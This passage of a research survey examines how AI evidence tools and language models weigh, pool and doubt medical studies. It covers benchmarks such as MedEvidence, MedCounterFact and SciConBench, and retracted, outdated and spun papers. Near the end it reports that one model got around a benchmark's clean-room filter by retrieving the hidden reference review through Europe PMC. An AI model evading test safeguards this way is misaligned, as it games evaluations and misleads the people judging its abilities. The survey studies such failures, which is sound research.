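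The Meter's percentages therefore cover a small selection of the literature, determined partly by the ranking. Older papers with positive results often have more citations than the later papers that contradict them, so a system that ranks by citations could favour the outdated answer, although ranking by recency has the opposite effect.

A February 2025 update to Consensus added information about the papers behind each answer, according to *Consensus.app now has a consensus meter* (Le Roy, 2025). For each category, users can see the average publication year, journal rank and citation count, and how many papers are "tier one", meaning randomized trials, systematic reviews or meta-analyses. Consensus also tags papers from "rigorous" journals, using a ranking from SciScore, a company whose software checks whether papers report methods such as blinding and randomization.

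These signals appear beside the percentages but don't change them. Tay (2025), a librarian, points out in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that a study of 50 people counts as much as one of 5,000, and a tiny effect as much as a large one. The journal tags are a weak guide because good journals also publish poor studies. A language model labels each study's design and can get it wrong. Even a correct "randomized trial" label doesn't show that the researchers ran the trial well.

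#### Does chess improve school results?

Tay asked Consensus whether chess training causally improves children's academic performance. The Meter counted 17 papers:

| Answer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 41% |
| Possibly | 2 | 12% |
| Mixed | 4 | 24% |
| No | 4 | 24% |

"Yes" is the most common answer, and "yes" and "possibly" together make up just over half. But none of the seven "yes" papers is tier one, and the tier-one papers tend to be negative. Tay concludes that the better evidence points to no causal effect. That is plausible, since children who choose to play chess may already do better at school, and a study without random assignment can't easily separate this from an effect of chess. In this example, the quality information corrects the impression the percentages give, but only users who open the details see it.

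Even then, a meta-analysis counts once, the same as a single trial, and some of the trials it pooled may be counted separately as well. The "no" category also doesn't separate trials too small to detect a useful effect from trials large enough to rule one out. The five trials at the start of this section would probably all appear as "no" if the software went by their abstracts. All five would be tier one, so the quality signals would make the wrong answer look stronger.

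Tay considers the Meter a form of vote counting, useful for a first look at a subject or for teaching students, and notes that Consensus doesn't recommend it as a substitute for a meta-analysis. It seems reasonable for those purposes, but a user who reads "41% yes" as a 41% chance that chess works has misunderstood it.

### MedEvidence: the reviewers' own studies

A system may give a wrong verdict because it searched poorly or because it reasoned poorly about the papers it found. MedEvidence tests only the reasoning by giving each model the studies that the Cochrane reviewers used.

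Polzak and colleagues started with 6,709 Cochrane publications from January 2014 to April 2024. They kept reviews with at most 12 included references, all with abstracts in PubMed, and wrote 284 questions by hand from 100 of these reviews. A typical question is whether fatigue is higher, lower or the same with a drug than with a placebo. The five possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

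The models received the full text of 114 of the 329 articles, those that were free to share, and only the abstracts of the rest. The researchers kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis reported usable numbers, which makes the test easier than real reviewing. They discarded conclusions most often because the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear figures for it.

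The final version of the paper by Polzak and colleagues, first released in May 2025, covers 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, a very large open model. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. The percentages fit a test of 250 questions, so the scores apparently leave out some of the 284 questions.

Size and training explained little of the difference between the better models. Accuracy rose with size up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then levelled off. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and often did worse. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored below DeepSeek V3.

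The studies themselves clearly helped. The researchers also changed the conditions for some of the models:

| Condition | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No studies, answering from memory | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Reviewers' studies | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Studies in random order | 57.2% | 54.8% |
| No written reasoning before the answer | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 57.5% | 61.9% |

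DeepSeek V3 scored 30 points higher when given the studies. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance, since the confidence interval for DeepSeek V3's main score runs from 56% to 68%.

#### Results by answer and by certainty

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. They rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". Polzak and colleagues link this to earlier findings that language models express too much confidence, and that training them on people's ratings of their answers increases the overconfidence.

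Models also matched the reviewers more often with each step up the GRADE scale, on which the reviewers rated their certainty in the evidence from very low to high. Part of the reason is that reviewers tend to answer "uncertain" or "insufficient" when the evidence is poor, and models rarely choose those labels.

One question drew on two trials that compared starting HIV drugs early or late in patients with cryptococcosis, a fungal infection. The outcome was a dangerous inflammation that can occur as the immune system recovers. One trial found no significant difference, and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. A model answered "higher", treating the one significant result as decisive. The reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the doctors who diagnosed the inflammation knew which treatment each patient had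 received.

#### An expert-style prompt

To see whether models do better when told how to weigh evidence, the researchers wrote a second prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane author. For every article, the model had to describe the study's design and population and grade the evidence using a table that ranked meta-analyses of randomized trials highest and expert opinion lowest. It then answered the question from its own summaries.

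The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by almost 20%. Models still did worse on low-certainty than on high-certainty evidence.

Two weaknesses in the prompt might explain part of the result. The prompt graded studies mostly by design, which doesn't help when all the studies are randomized trials that differ in size or quality. It also had models answer from summaries, which can leave out the numbers a meta-analysis needs. This prompt didn't help, but one that asked for the numbers and the pooled estimate might do better.

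### How much does disagreement explain?

In MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 92% of the questions where every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of those where none did. Several features of the test make it harder to attribute this gap to trouble with conflicting studies.

Agreement here means agreement with the review, so studies that disagree with it may still agree with one another. In the CPR question, all three trials found no significant difference, but the reviewers' answer was "higher". The 41% therefore includes questions on which the studies were unanimous but the reviewers reached another conclusion by pooling them or judging them unreliable.

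DeepSeek V3 also decided which studies agreed with the review. The researchers showed it one study at a time and recorded agreement if it gave the review's answer. For a question with only one study, DeepSeek V3 therefore answered nearly the same question from the same text twice, once for the agreement label and once for the test. It would usually give the same answer both times, so the label partly reflects whether DeepSeek V3 gets the question right. The other models showed the same trend without having set the labels, which makes the pattern more credible, although they may share many of DeepSeek V3's mistakes.

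To check DeepSeek V3's agreement labels, two clinicians each answered 50 questions from a single study. Their labels matched the model's 74% of the time, so about a quarter of the labels are open to dispute.

No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study, where there was no disagreement to reconcile, and accuracy had no clear relationship to the number of studies. The 100 reviews contributed only 329 articles, about three each, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle 20 or 30 trials with conflicting results.

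#### Are the models wrong, or the labels?

Some of the errors depend on how the reviewers phrased their conclusions. Two questions with similar evidence have different correct answers:

| Question | Results of the trials | Review's answer | A model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevent strokes better than drugs? | Three trials, none significant in its main analysis (P = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08) | No difference | Uncertain effect (DeepSeek V3) |
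| Does restricting fluids during surgery cause more major complications than adjusting them to the patient? | Four direct comparisons, none significant, two of which had higher rates with restriction (15% against 5%, and 8% against 2%) | Uncertain effect | No difference (GPT-4.1) |

Both models lost the point, although each gave the answer that was correct for the other question. The labels follow the reviewers' wording, so "no significant difference" became "no difference" however wide the confidence interval was. GPT-4.1 made a real mistake, because a rate three times as high in one trial isn't evidence that the treatments are equivalent. DeepSeek V3's "uncertain effect" seems defensible, because the third trial came close to significance and some of its secondary analyses found fewer strokes.

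Neither prompt defined the five labels, so a model could not know that the researchers counted "may reduce" as "lower", just like "reduces". A cautious model that chose "uncertain effect" for a low-certainty benefit would be marked wrong. The researchers also discarded conclusions in which reviewers found a difference but were very uncertain about it, which removed some of the hardest cases. Worked examples might teach a model the labeling conventions. Three examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 45% to 63%, but part of that gain probably came from learning the required answer format, which it had often failed to follow.

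MedEvidence also includes a question on whether two doses of the cholera vaccine Dukoral, with or without a booster, change the risk of cholera over two years compared with a placebo. The expected answer is "lower", which 15 of 24 models gave. DeepSeek V3 correctly reported the efficacy figures from both Peruvian trials, but then compared two doses with three doses instead of with a placebo and answered "higher". This was clearly wrong, although its answer did mention that two doses alone gave no protection in Lima, which the review's single estimate does not show.

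All the models got the same 53 test questions wrong. Some of these probably reflect the reviewers' conventions or information that the models never received. Others are shared mistakes.

#### How do people do on the same test?

The first version of the paper had no human comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the questions. For the final version, three clinicians with an average of four years' experience each answered 20 questions using the same texts the models had received, taking about ten minutes per question. They scored 65%, 75% and 75%, an average of 72%.

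Polzak and colleagues conclude that no model matched the best clinician. But a score of 75% on 20 questions has a confidence interval of roughly 50% to 90%, which includes DeepSeek V3's 62%. The clinicians also answered only a small sample of the questions used to score the models. The comparison suggests that clinicians reading quickly and the best models of early 2025 were in a similar range, with the clinicians probably ahead.

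The clinicians often disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But for every question, at least one clinician matched the review, which suggests that the texts usually contained enough information to reach the review's answer.

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 62% doesn't show how well current systems perform. Newer models may have closed much of the gap with the clinicians, but even a model that read the evidence perfectly would lose points where the labels follow the reviewers' wording.

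### Other kinds of conflict

Researchers have also built tests in which documents contradict each other or contradict what the model learned in training. Polzak and colleagues describe several. ConflictingQA gives models web pages for and against 238 contentious claims from many fields. ClashEval changes a value in a document, in some cases a fact about a drug, and checks whether the model answers from the document or from its training. ConflictBank and KNOT use factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, with conflicts caused by misinformation, outdated facts or faulty logic.

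In most of these tests, the right response is to find the reliable source and ignore the other. But two medical trials with different results can both be sound, so choosing between them is often wrong. A system that learned to pick the more trustworthy document would still fail the donepezil question, where the answer comes from combining the results. Llama 4 Scout made this mistake on a MedEvidence question about length of hospital stay after two types of pancreatic surgery. One study found similar stays, another found a shorter stay with one of the operations, and a third gave no direct comparison. The model relied on the second study and answered "lower", whereas the reviewers had pooled the data and found no difference.

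### Doing the arithmetic

DeepSeek V3's published answers compare the studies in words without pooling their numbers. One question was about preventing infections after breast cancer surgery, and the model had seven papers, only some of which found a significant benefit from antibiotics. It suggested that the effect might depend on the type of operation and then answered "lower". This matched the reviewers' conclusion, but the model's reasoning didn't establish whether the type of operation mattered or the smaller trials had missed the effect.

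Pooling takes only a few lines of code once a system has the numbers, so an agent that can run code could do it. In 2024, Reason and colleagues tested part of this process by having a language model extract figures from abstracts and write the code for a meta-analysis. Polzak and colleagues call those results encouraging, but the study covered only four cases.

Getting the numbers is harder because an abstract may give a P value without the number of cases, or leave out the outcome altogether, and a paywall may hide the rest of the paper. Better models benefited from full text, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 4.8 points higher than with abstracts alone. Many weaker models did worse with full text, probably because they lost track of the relevant result in a long document.

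Code also can't determine which trials belong together. In the chess example, a program could pool all 17 papers and report a precise benefit, but the result would mix randomized trials with studies of children who had chosen to play. For the Shanchol trials, it could compute the risk ratio of 0.36 and flag the I² of 95%, but telling a parent whether that average applies to their child would also require details of how the researchers ran each trial and how old the participants were.

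## Do systems notice weak, faulty or retracted studies?

A careful synthesis can often explain why sound studies disagree, but a faulty study's result should count for little or nothing. Its researchers may have run it badly or described a failed result as a success. The journal may have retracted the paper, or later research may have overturned it. A system that accepts such a study can give the wrong verdict even if it finds every relevant paper and pools the numbers correctly.

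### Evidence that can't be true

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models would doubt impossible results. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions in MedEvidence, the test built from Cochrane reviews, along with the trials that answer them. They kept only questions whose answer was "higher", "lower" or "no difference". GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment, everywhere it appeared in the question and the trial reports, with one of four things:

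- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment that doesn't fit the condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas

The numbers and the descriptions of the trials stayed the same. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions, leaving 809 pairs of questions and evidence.

Nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions and could answer "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they answered "uncertain" more often for the strange treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers for both. Asking them to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Telling them to be sceptical helped a little, but even then every model's "uncertain" rate was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the strange treatments.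 Larger models were no more sensitive to the difference than small ones, and neither was a model with extra medical training.

One model's written reasoning suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another's included a plan for calculating the results for the "ladder arm" of a trial. A few responses contained objections, including one about an article's reliability because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. But when the treatment was a poison, up to 80% of the answers showed no hesitation.

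Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell objects from treatments using the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After about six mentions of "toaster" in a trial report, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. Mentions scattered through random medical sentences did not have this effect.

### Should a system believe what it reads?

Retrieval is useful only if the retrieved text can add to or override what the model learned in training. A model that dismissed every surprising result would reject real discoveries along with bad studies.

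For this reason, not every answer in MedCounterFact that follows the evidence is a mistake. Real new drugs also have names the model has never seen, so accepting a trial of "blirbex" is reasonable. Doctors sometimes find new uses for old drugs, so an unexpected treatment could be right too. Accepting the objects and poisons is a clearer failure, although the questions ask what "these studies" show, so a model that reports the result has answered them. The best response would report the result and warn that it can't be right. Models could have done this when Mo and colleagues let them answer freely, but they rarely expressed doubt.

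Mo and colleagues think that models should usually follow the supplied text but question improbable evidence, as a clinician would. They leave open how improbable evidence must be before a model should question it, and argue that current models have no such threshold.

Mo and colleagues also tried two remedies on two small models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the model answered from memory first and then received its own answer alongside the evidence. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. They conclude that the solution probably has to come from training, though they didn't test any training methods.

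MedCounterFact does not change the trials' methods, so it tests only whether a model uses its general knowledge to doubt a result. Most bad studies concern plausible treatments, and a system has to examine how the researchers did the work to catch them.

### How an automated audit works

Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, describe a system that does this. It works in five steps:

1. **Prepare each paper.** Software splits the paper into passages, and a language model records its funding, conflicts of interest and data availability, and which of 11 checks apply to it.
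2. **Audit the methods.** The model marks each applicable check as a pass (1), uncertain (0.5) or a fail (0). The average is the paper's quality score.
3. **Discount repetition.** The software measures how closely the paper's passages match those already counted. The paper's contribution is quality × (1 − overlap).
4. **Add up the evidence.** The software totals the contributions of supporting papers (S), refuting papers (R) and neutral papers (N), and calculates ln((S + λ) / (R + λ)) − α × ln(1 + N). A logistic function then turns this into a score between 0 and 1.
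5. **Set the bar.** The score has to reach a threshold between 0.5 and 0.95, which depends on how bold the claim is and rises as more papers become available.

Suppose two papers support a claim and a third refutes it. The supporting papers each pass 70% of their checks, but half of the second repeats the first, so they contribute 0.70 and 0.35. The refuting paper passes 90% and contributes 0.90. With no neutral papers and a negligible λ, the score is S / (S + R), or 1.05 / 1.95 = 0.54. Counting each paper equally would give 0.67.

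The formula is less useful when the only paper is a bad one. With λ at 0.1, for example, a single supporting paper scores 0.80 if it passes 30% of its checks and 0.91 if it passes 90%. Mohole and colleagues set λ and α by trying different values on 60 claims from SciFact.

They tested the system on 100 claims, drawn largely from retracted papers, at four stages as later studies appeared. The comparison systems were prompts that imitated four published methods and used the same evidence. The table gives the macro-F1 scores:

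| Evidence available | VERIRAG | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| First findings | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Some conflicting studies | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| More later studies | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Latest evidence | 0.65 | 0.53 |

VERIRAG clearly did better than the other systems, but only about one claim in 21 was valid. A program that called every claim invalid would have a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Most of the other systems scored below that, and VERIRAG's first score is only slightly above it. The test also included only about five valid claims, too few to estimate how often the audit rejects sound research.

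VERIRAG rightly rejected a claim from a retracted paper on rat lungs because the paper had no power calculation (an estimate of how many subjects a study needs), no account of missing data and no check for outliers. Many sound laboratory papers omit the same things, so this example suggests that VERIRAG might often reject claims from sound papers too.

The 11 checks also don't cover how the researchers assigned people to groups or whether participants knew which treatment they had received, two of the main things Cochrane reviewers look for. The Dhaka trial that tested the cholera vaccine Shanchol without a placebo would lose no points for that.

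An audit of this kind can judge only what researchers wrote. VERIRAG accepted a claim that low oxygen causes inflammation in "all" types of arterial plaque because the text of the retracted paper said so, although one of the paper's figures showed no significant effect in early plaques. A carefully faked paper with a complete methods section would probably pass too. Mohole and colleagues tested the audit only by comparing the judgements of two other language models, which agreed on 70% to 99% of papers, depending on the check.

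### Do models rate quality as people do?

Physiotherapy researchers often rate trials from 0 to 10 on the PEDro scale. It has 11 yes/no items, such as whether the people who assessed the outcomes knew each patient's treatment, and 10 of them count towards the score. Valera-Calero, Monclús-Díez and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Item-Level Disagreement Between Researchers and ChatGPT on the PEDro Scale*, compared GPT-5's ratings of 227 trials with those in published systematic reviews. They report an average of 6.54 for GPT-5 and 5.66 for the reviewers, and conclude that GPT-5 is modestly too generous.

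These two averages aren't comparable because GPT-5's includes the first item and the reviewers' leaves it out, according to the same paper's counts for each item. On the ten items that count toward the score, GPT-5 averaged 5.58, slightly below the reviewers. It was more lenient than the reviewers mainly on the first item, which it marked "yes" for 96% of trials, compared with 68% for the reviewers.

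GPT-5 and the reviewers disagreed on 230 of the 2,270 ratings that count. Valera-Calero and colleagues re-examined these disagreements and sided with GPT-5 on 92. So GPT-5 made more mistakes, but the published reviews also contained quite a few, even with at least two raters per trial.

Models were too strict when they used Cochrane's tools for rating the risk of bias. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) had four models from early 2025 rate 100 trials with the original tool and 100 with its replacement, RoB 2. Agreement with published ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement), was between 0.27 and 0.39 on the original tool and between 0.06 and 0.13 on RoB 2. Three of the four models rated most of the RoB 2 trials as having at least "some concerns", including many that reviewers had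 rated low risk.

Part of the problem was that the models couldn't fetch the trials' protocols, where researchers state their plans in advance, even after finding the registration numbers. But overall agreement barely changed when Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the reviewers' answers for the part that needs a protocol.

The published RoB 2 ratings are a weak standard. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a study in which agreement between experienced reviewers had a kappa of only 0.16. Models do better when a sentence in the paper is enough to decide the rating. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites accuracy above 85% on a simplified version of the original RoB tool.

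### Abstracts that spin a null result

Before a trial starts, researchers name a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. When it shows no significant benefit, some write the abstract to suggest success anyway, for example by stressing a subgroup that did better, a practice known as spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

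In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how spin affects 22 models from 2024 or earlier. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin, which another team had rewritten to remove it. In one trial, a breast cancer drug did not slow the disease significantly more than its comparator (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract called the drug "at least as effective" and an additional treatment option, while the rewritten one called it "not more effective".

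The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, they rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. Cancer specialists who answered the same question in the earlier study rated it only 0.71 points higher. When models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, the spin carried over into the summaries.

Gullibility doesn't explain all of this gap, because some of the rewritten abstracts report different numbers. For a trial of cervical examinations, the original abstract gave a significant result for women with mildly abnormal tests, while the rewritten version gave the non-significant result for all participants. GPT-4o mini lowered its rating from 7 to 3, which was partly a sensible response to the new information. But the specialists also read the rewritten abstracts, and their ratings changed much less.

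Spin is a particular risk for verdict systems because most use only abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for fraud or serious errors, but the papers remain online and in training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access about 161 widely discussed articles retracted before October 2023. Given an article's title and abstract, the models wrongly answered in 82% to 88% of cases that it had not been retracted. When they recognized a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

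AI tools that can search don't necessarily notice retracted studies. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, ten of them among the most cited ever retracted. For each article, they asked each tool to give an overview of the subject, list relevant articles, summarize the retracted article, say whether it was retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT running GPT-5 did best, getting all five right for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools built for research, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not get all five right for any article.

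The tools also cited retracted articles without a warning when asked about the subject in general. SciSpace did so for 8 of the 15 articles, Consensus for 6 and ChatGPT for 3. A tool with a low count didn't necessarily recognize the retractions, since it may not have found the papers. OpenEvidence, the service for clinicians, covered only some of the articles. It did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retractions.

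*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 did so for 53 and DeepSeek for one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so here too a good result like DeepSeek's may mean only that the chatbot rarely found the paper.

### Findings that no longer hold

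A study or guideline that was sound when published can be wrong a few years later. In 2024, for example, the European Association of Urology recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some urinary tract cancers. It removed the recommendation in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for that use, as *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A system that retrieves the 2024 guideline would find no sign in it that the recommendation was later removed.

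Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals, 87 of them medical. They counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly from memory. They then gave the model one outdated document and asked again. GPT-5.5 changed to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions.

Prompt instructions make a large difference to how often models follow outdated documents. In one comparison, a document plainly labelled as outdated overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many retrieval systems include such instructions to stop models from relying on memory. When the document was up to date, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of cases.

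Some errors remain even when a model has both the old recommendation and the new evidence. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but it included every important part of the revision in only 77.9%. The missing details are often who should get the treatment or how strongly the guideline recommends it. Without them, a yes/no answer might be right for people in general but wrong for a particular patient.

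### What helps, and how many good studies does it cost?

Yun and colleagues had models decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. This cut the gap between ratings of the two versions from 3.38 points to 1.14, close to the specialists' 0.71. It helped less on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, where the models identified spin with only 60% accuracy.

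Spin detectors also flag abstracts without spin. In a test on 60 abstracts, the detector in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* caught every abstract with spin but wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts. If its error rate stayed the same, about one in eight of those flags was false.

A safer approach is to ask whether the trial met its primary outcome, which has a factual answer. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, this question about 250 cancer trials. It was right 92% of the time when given only the conclusions and 97% when given the title and full abstract. Ten trials looked positive from the conclusions but not from the full abstract, and in six of them the conclusions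 never mentioned the primary outcome. A system that asks this question can correct for much of the spin without discarding any study, although the test covered only simple trials from leading journals.

The question doesn't help if researchers switched the primary outcome after seeing the results. Ajdovec and colleagues had three small models vote on whether a planned outcome matched the one reported. The vote was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but it missed 21% of the true matches, each of which would wrongly look like a switch.

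Retraction should be the easiest problem to fix, because a program can look up each paper in Crossref's records or PubMed's retraction notices, as Labenbacher and colleagues recommend. None of these studies tested such a check, but models can use retraction information when the system supplies it. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three articles with "RETRACTED" in the title, and the three models, given the full text, recognized them as retracted in eight of nine cases.

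Checking for retractions would exclude few good studies, though a retracted paper's conclusion can still be right. One of the 15 articles in Labenbacher and colleagues' test was a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the journal retracted in 2018 because of errors in how the researchers had assigned participants. They published a corrected analysis at the same time, with similar results, so a system that excludes the original has to find the corrected version.

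Asking a model to find the errors itself has a much greater drawback. Thelwall asked the same three models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. The models answered yes for between 58% and almost 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles and found plausible problems in only two, and those problems were too complex to confirm. A system that acted on the models' answers would reject most of the literature.

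Ahmed and colleagues tested outdated evidence by showing models the same document with two different dates for the question, one before and one after the recommendation changed. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. This requires a record of when each recommendation expired, which most databases don't have. Ranking newer documents higher is easier, but it reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10 points, and wrong dates could make outdated documents rank higher. When Zeng and colleagues told a small model to prioritize the revised evidence, its clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, with no clear change in how often it included the whole revision.

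False alarms do the most harm when systems judge study quality. Of the four models Nyrhi and colleagues tested with RoB 2, ChatGPT o3 was the best at finding trials with a high risk of bias. Based on its reported rates, it caught about 11 of the 20 high-risk trials in the set of 100, and also flagged about 18 of the other 80. Some of those 18 may deserve the flag, given how often human raters disagree, but a system that discarded every flagged trial would lose more acceptable trials than bad ones.

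Cochrane reviewers usually keep a flawed trial and lower their certainty in the result, which is safer than leaving it out. If a system rejected the Dhaka trial because it had no placebo, the estimated two-year reduction in cholera cases from two doses of Shanchol would rise from 64% to 76%.

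## How close does a system that searches for itself come to a Cochrane review?

Many of the tests described so far isolate one step. In MedEvidence, for example, models receive the studies that the Cochrane reviewers used, so a poor search can't cause a wrong answer. But a person who types in a question depends on every step working, including the search.

In two benchmarks from 2026, an agent receives a question drawn from a recent Cochrane review, searches for evidence and writes an answer, which a language model then compares with the reviewers' conclusions. SciConBench, which Jung and colleagues released in June and have updated since, scores every fact in the answer. The smaller test in *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) uses a marking scheme with points and penalties.

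### Keeping the review out of reach

Leakage occurs when a system has access to the reference answer, so its score overstates its ability. The model's training data may have included the review, or a search may return the review or a news story about it. An earlier edition of the review may also have reached the same conclusion.

Testing on new reviews avoids most of the leakage from training data. Jung and colleagues chose 268 reviews published after the end of January 2025, the latest date covered by the training data of any model in their original test. Gumus used 50 reviews first published between 2 July and 13 October 2026. New reviews include older trials, though, so a model may still have memorized the main ones.

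To stop leakage through search, both benchmarks include a clean-room evaluation, in which the agent can search the literature but can't see the reference review. SciConBench uses software to filter everything that a search tool returns. It removes Cochrane's web pages, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks any web page whose text contains "Cochrane" or that title. In a check of 150 tool results, the filter caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of a reference review, but missed some indirect ones, such as news coverage.

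Without a filter, agents would often come across such material. For most systems, the filter removed results in 50–82% of Google searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier and using it to request the text from Europe PMC, a free database of biomedical papers. Jung and colleagues have since closed that route.

Gumus set an earlier cut-off, limiting the agents to records published up to the date of the reviewers' search and excluding all Cochrane reviews.

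Both conditions resemble real use. If a recent Cochrane review exists, a user wants the system to find it and report it correctly. If none exists, the system has to work from the trials, as it does in the clean room. The clean room is somewhat harder than real use, because it also hides older Cochrane reviews that the system could otherwise read.

### A score for every fact

Jung and colleagues turn the stated objective of each review into a question and use the reviewers' concluding paragraph as the reference answer. Medical students checked 100 of the questions and rated 92% as faithful to the review. Language models then split the agent's answer and the reference answer into individual facts, with an average of about ten per reference answer.

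Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the two sets of facts and calculates:

factual precision = (share of the answer's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

factual recall = share of the reference facts that the answer contains

The F1 score combines precision and recall, as it does for labels. OpenEvidence wrote nearly 30 facts per answer. The review supported about 60% of them, contradicted 3%, and did not mention or support the rest, so precision was 0.60 × (1 − 0.03) = 0.58.

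Even a correct remark about how a drug works lowers precision if the review doesn't discuss it. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower precision and higher recall.

Two doctors labelled 248 facts to check the model used as a judge, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave the same label to only 69% of the facts for precision and 83% for recall. The model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for the model, but the doctors' disagreement means that even their precision labels are uncertain.

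Jung and colleagues also submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews as if an agent had written them, and these scored 0.95. So the pipeline lowers the score only slightly when an answer closely matches the reference. An independent expert would probably score below 0.95, perhaps well below, because they would choose other words and might emphasise other outcomes, but nobody has measured this.

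### What the agents scored

The table gives F1 scores for the eight original systems, then for two open models that Jung and colleagues added later. "Deep research" agents run many searches before they write a report.

| System | From memory | Review findable | Review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
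| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity, 100 reviews) | Not tested | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | Not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu (Ai2) | Not tested | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |

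Hiding the review lowered every score. The score of o3-deep-research, the best of the original systems, fell by a third. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent synthesis is retrieval of the finished review.

Seven models, including two not in the table, also answered from memory, without any tools. Compared with those answers, searching with the review hidden changed their scores by between −0.045 and +0.022. The full test can reliably detect differences of about 0.037, so no model clearly gained from searching the trials for itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers covered more of the reference facts after searching, 33% against 27%, but its precision fell from 0.46 to 0.35.

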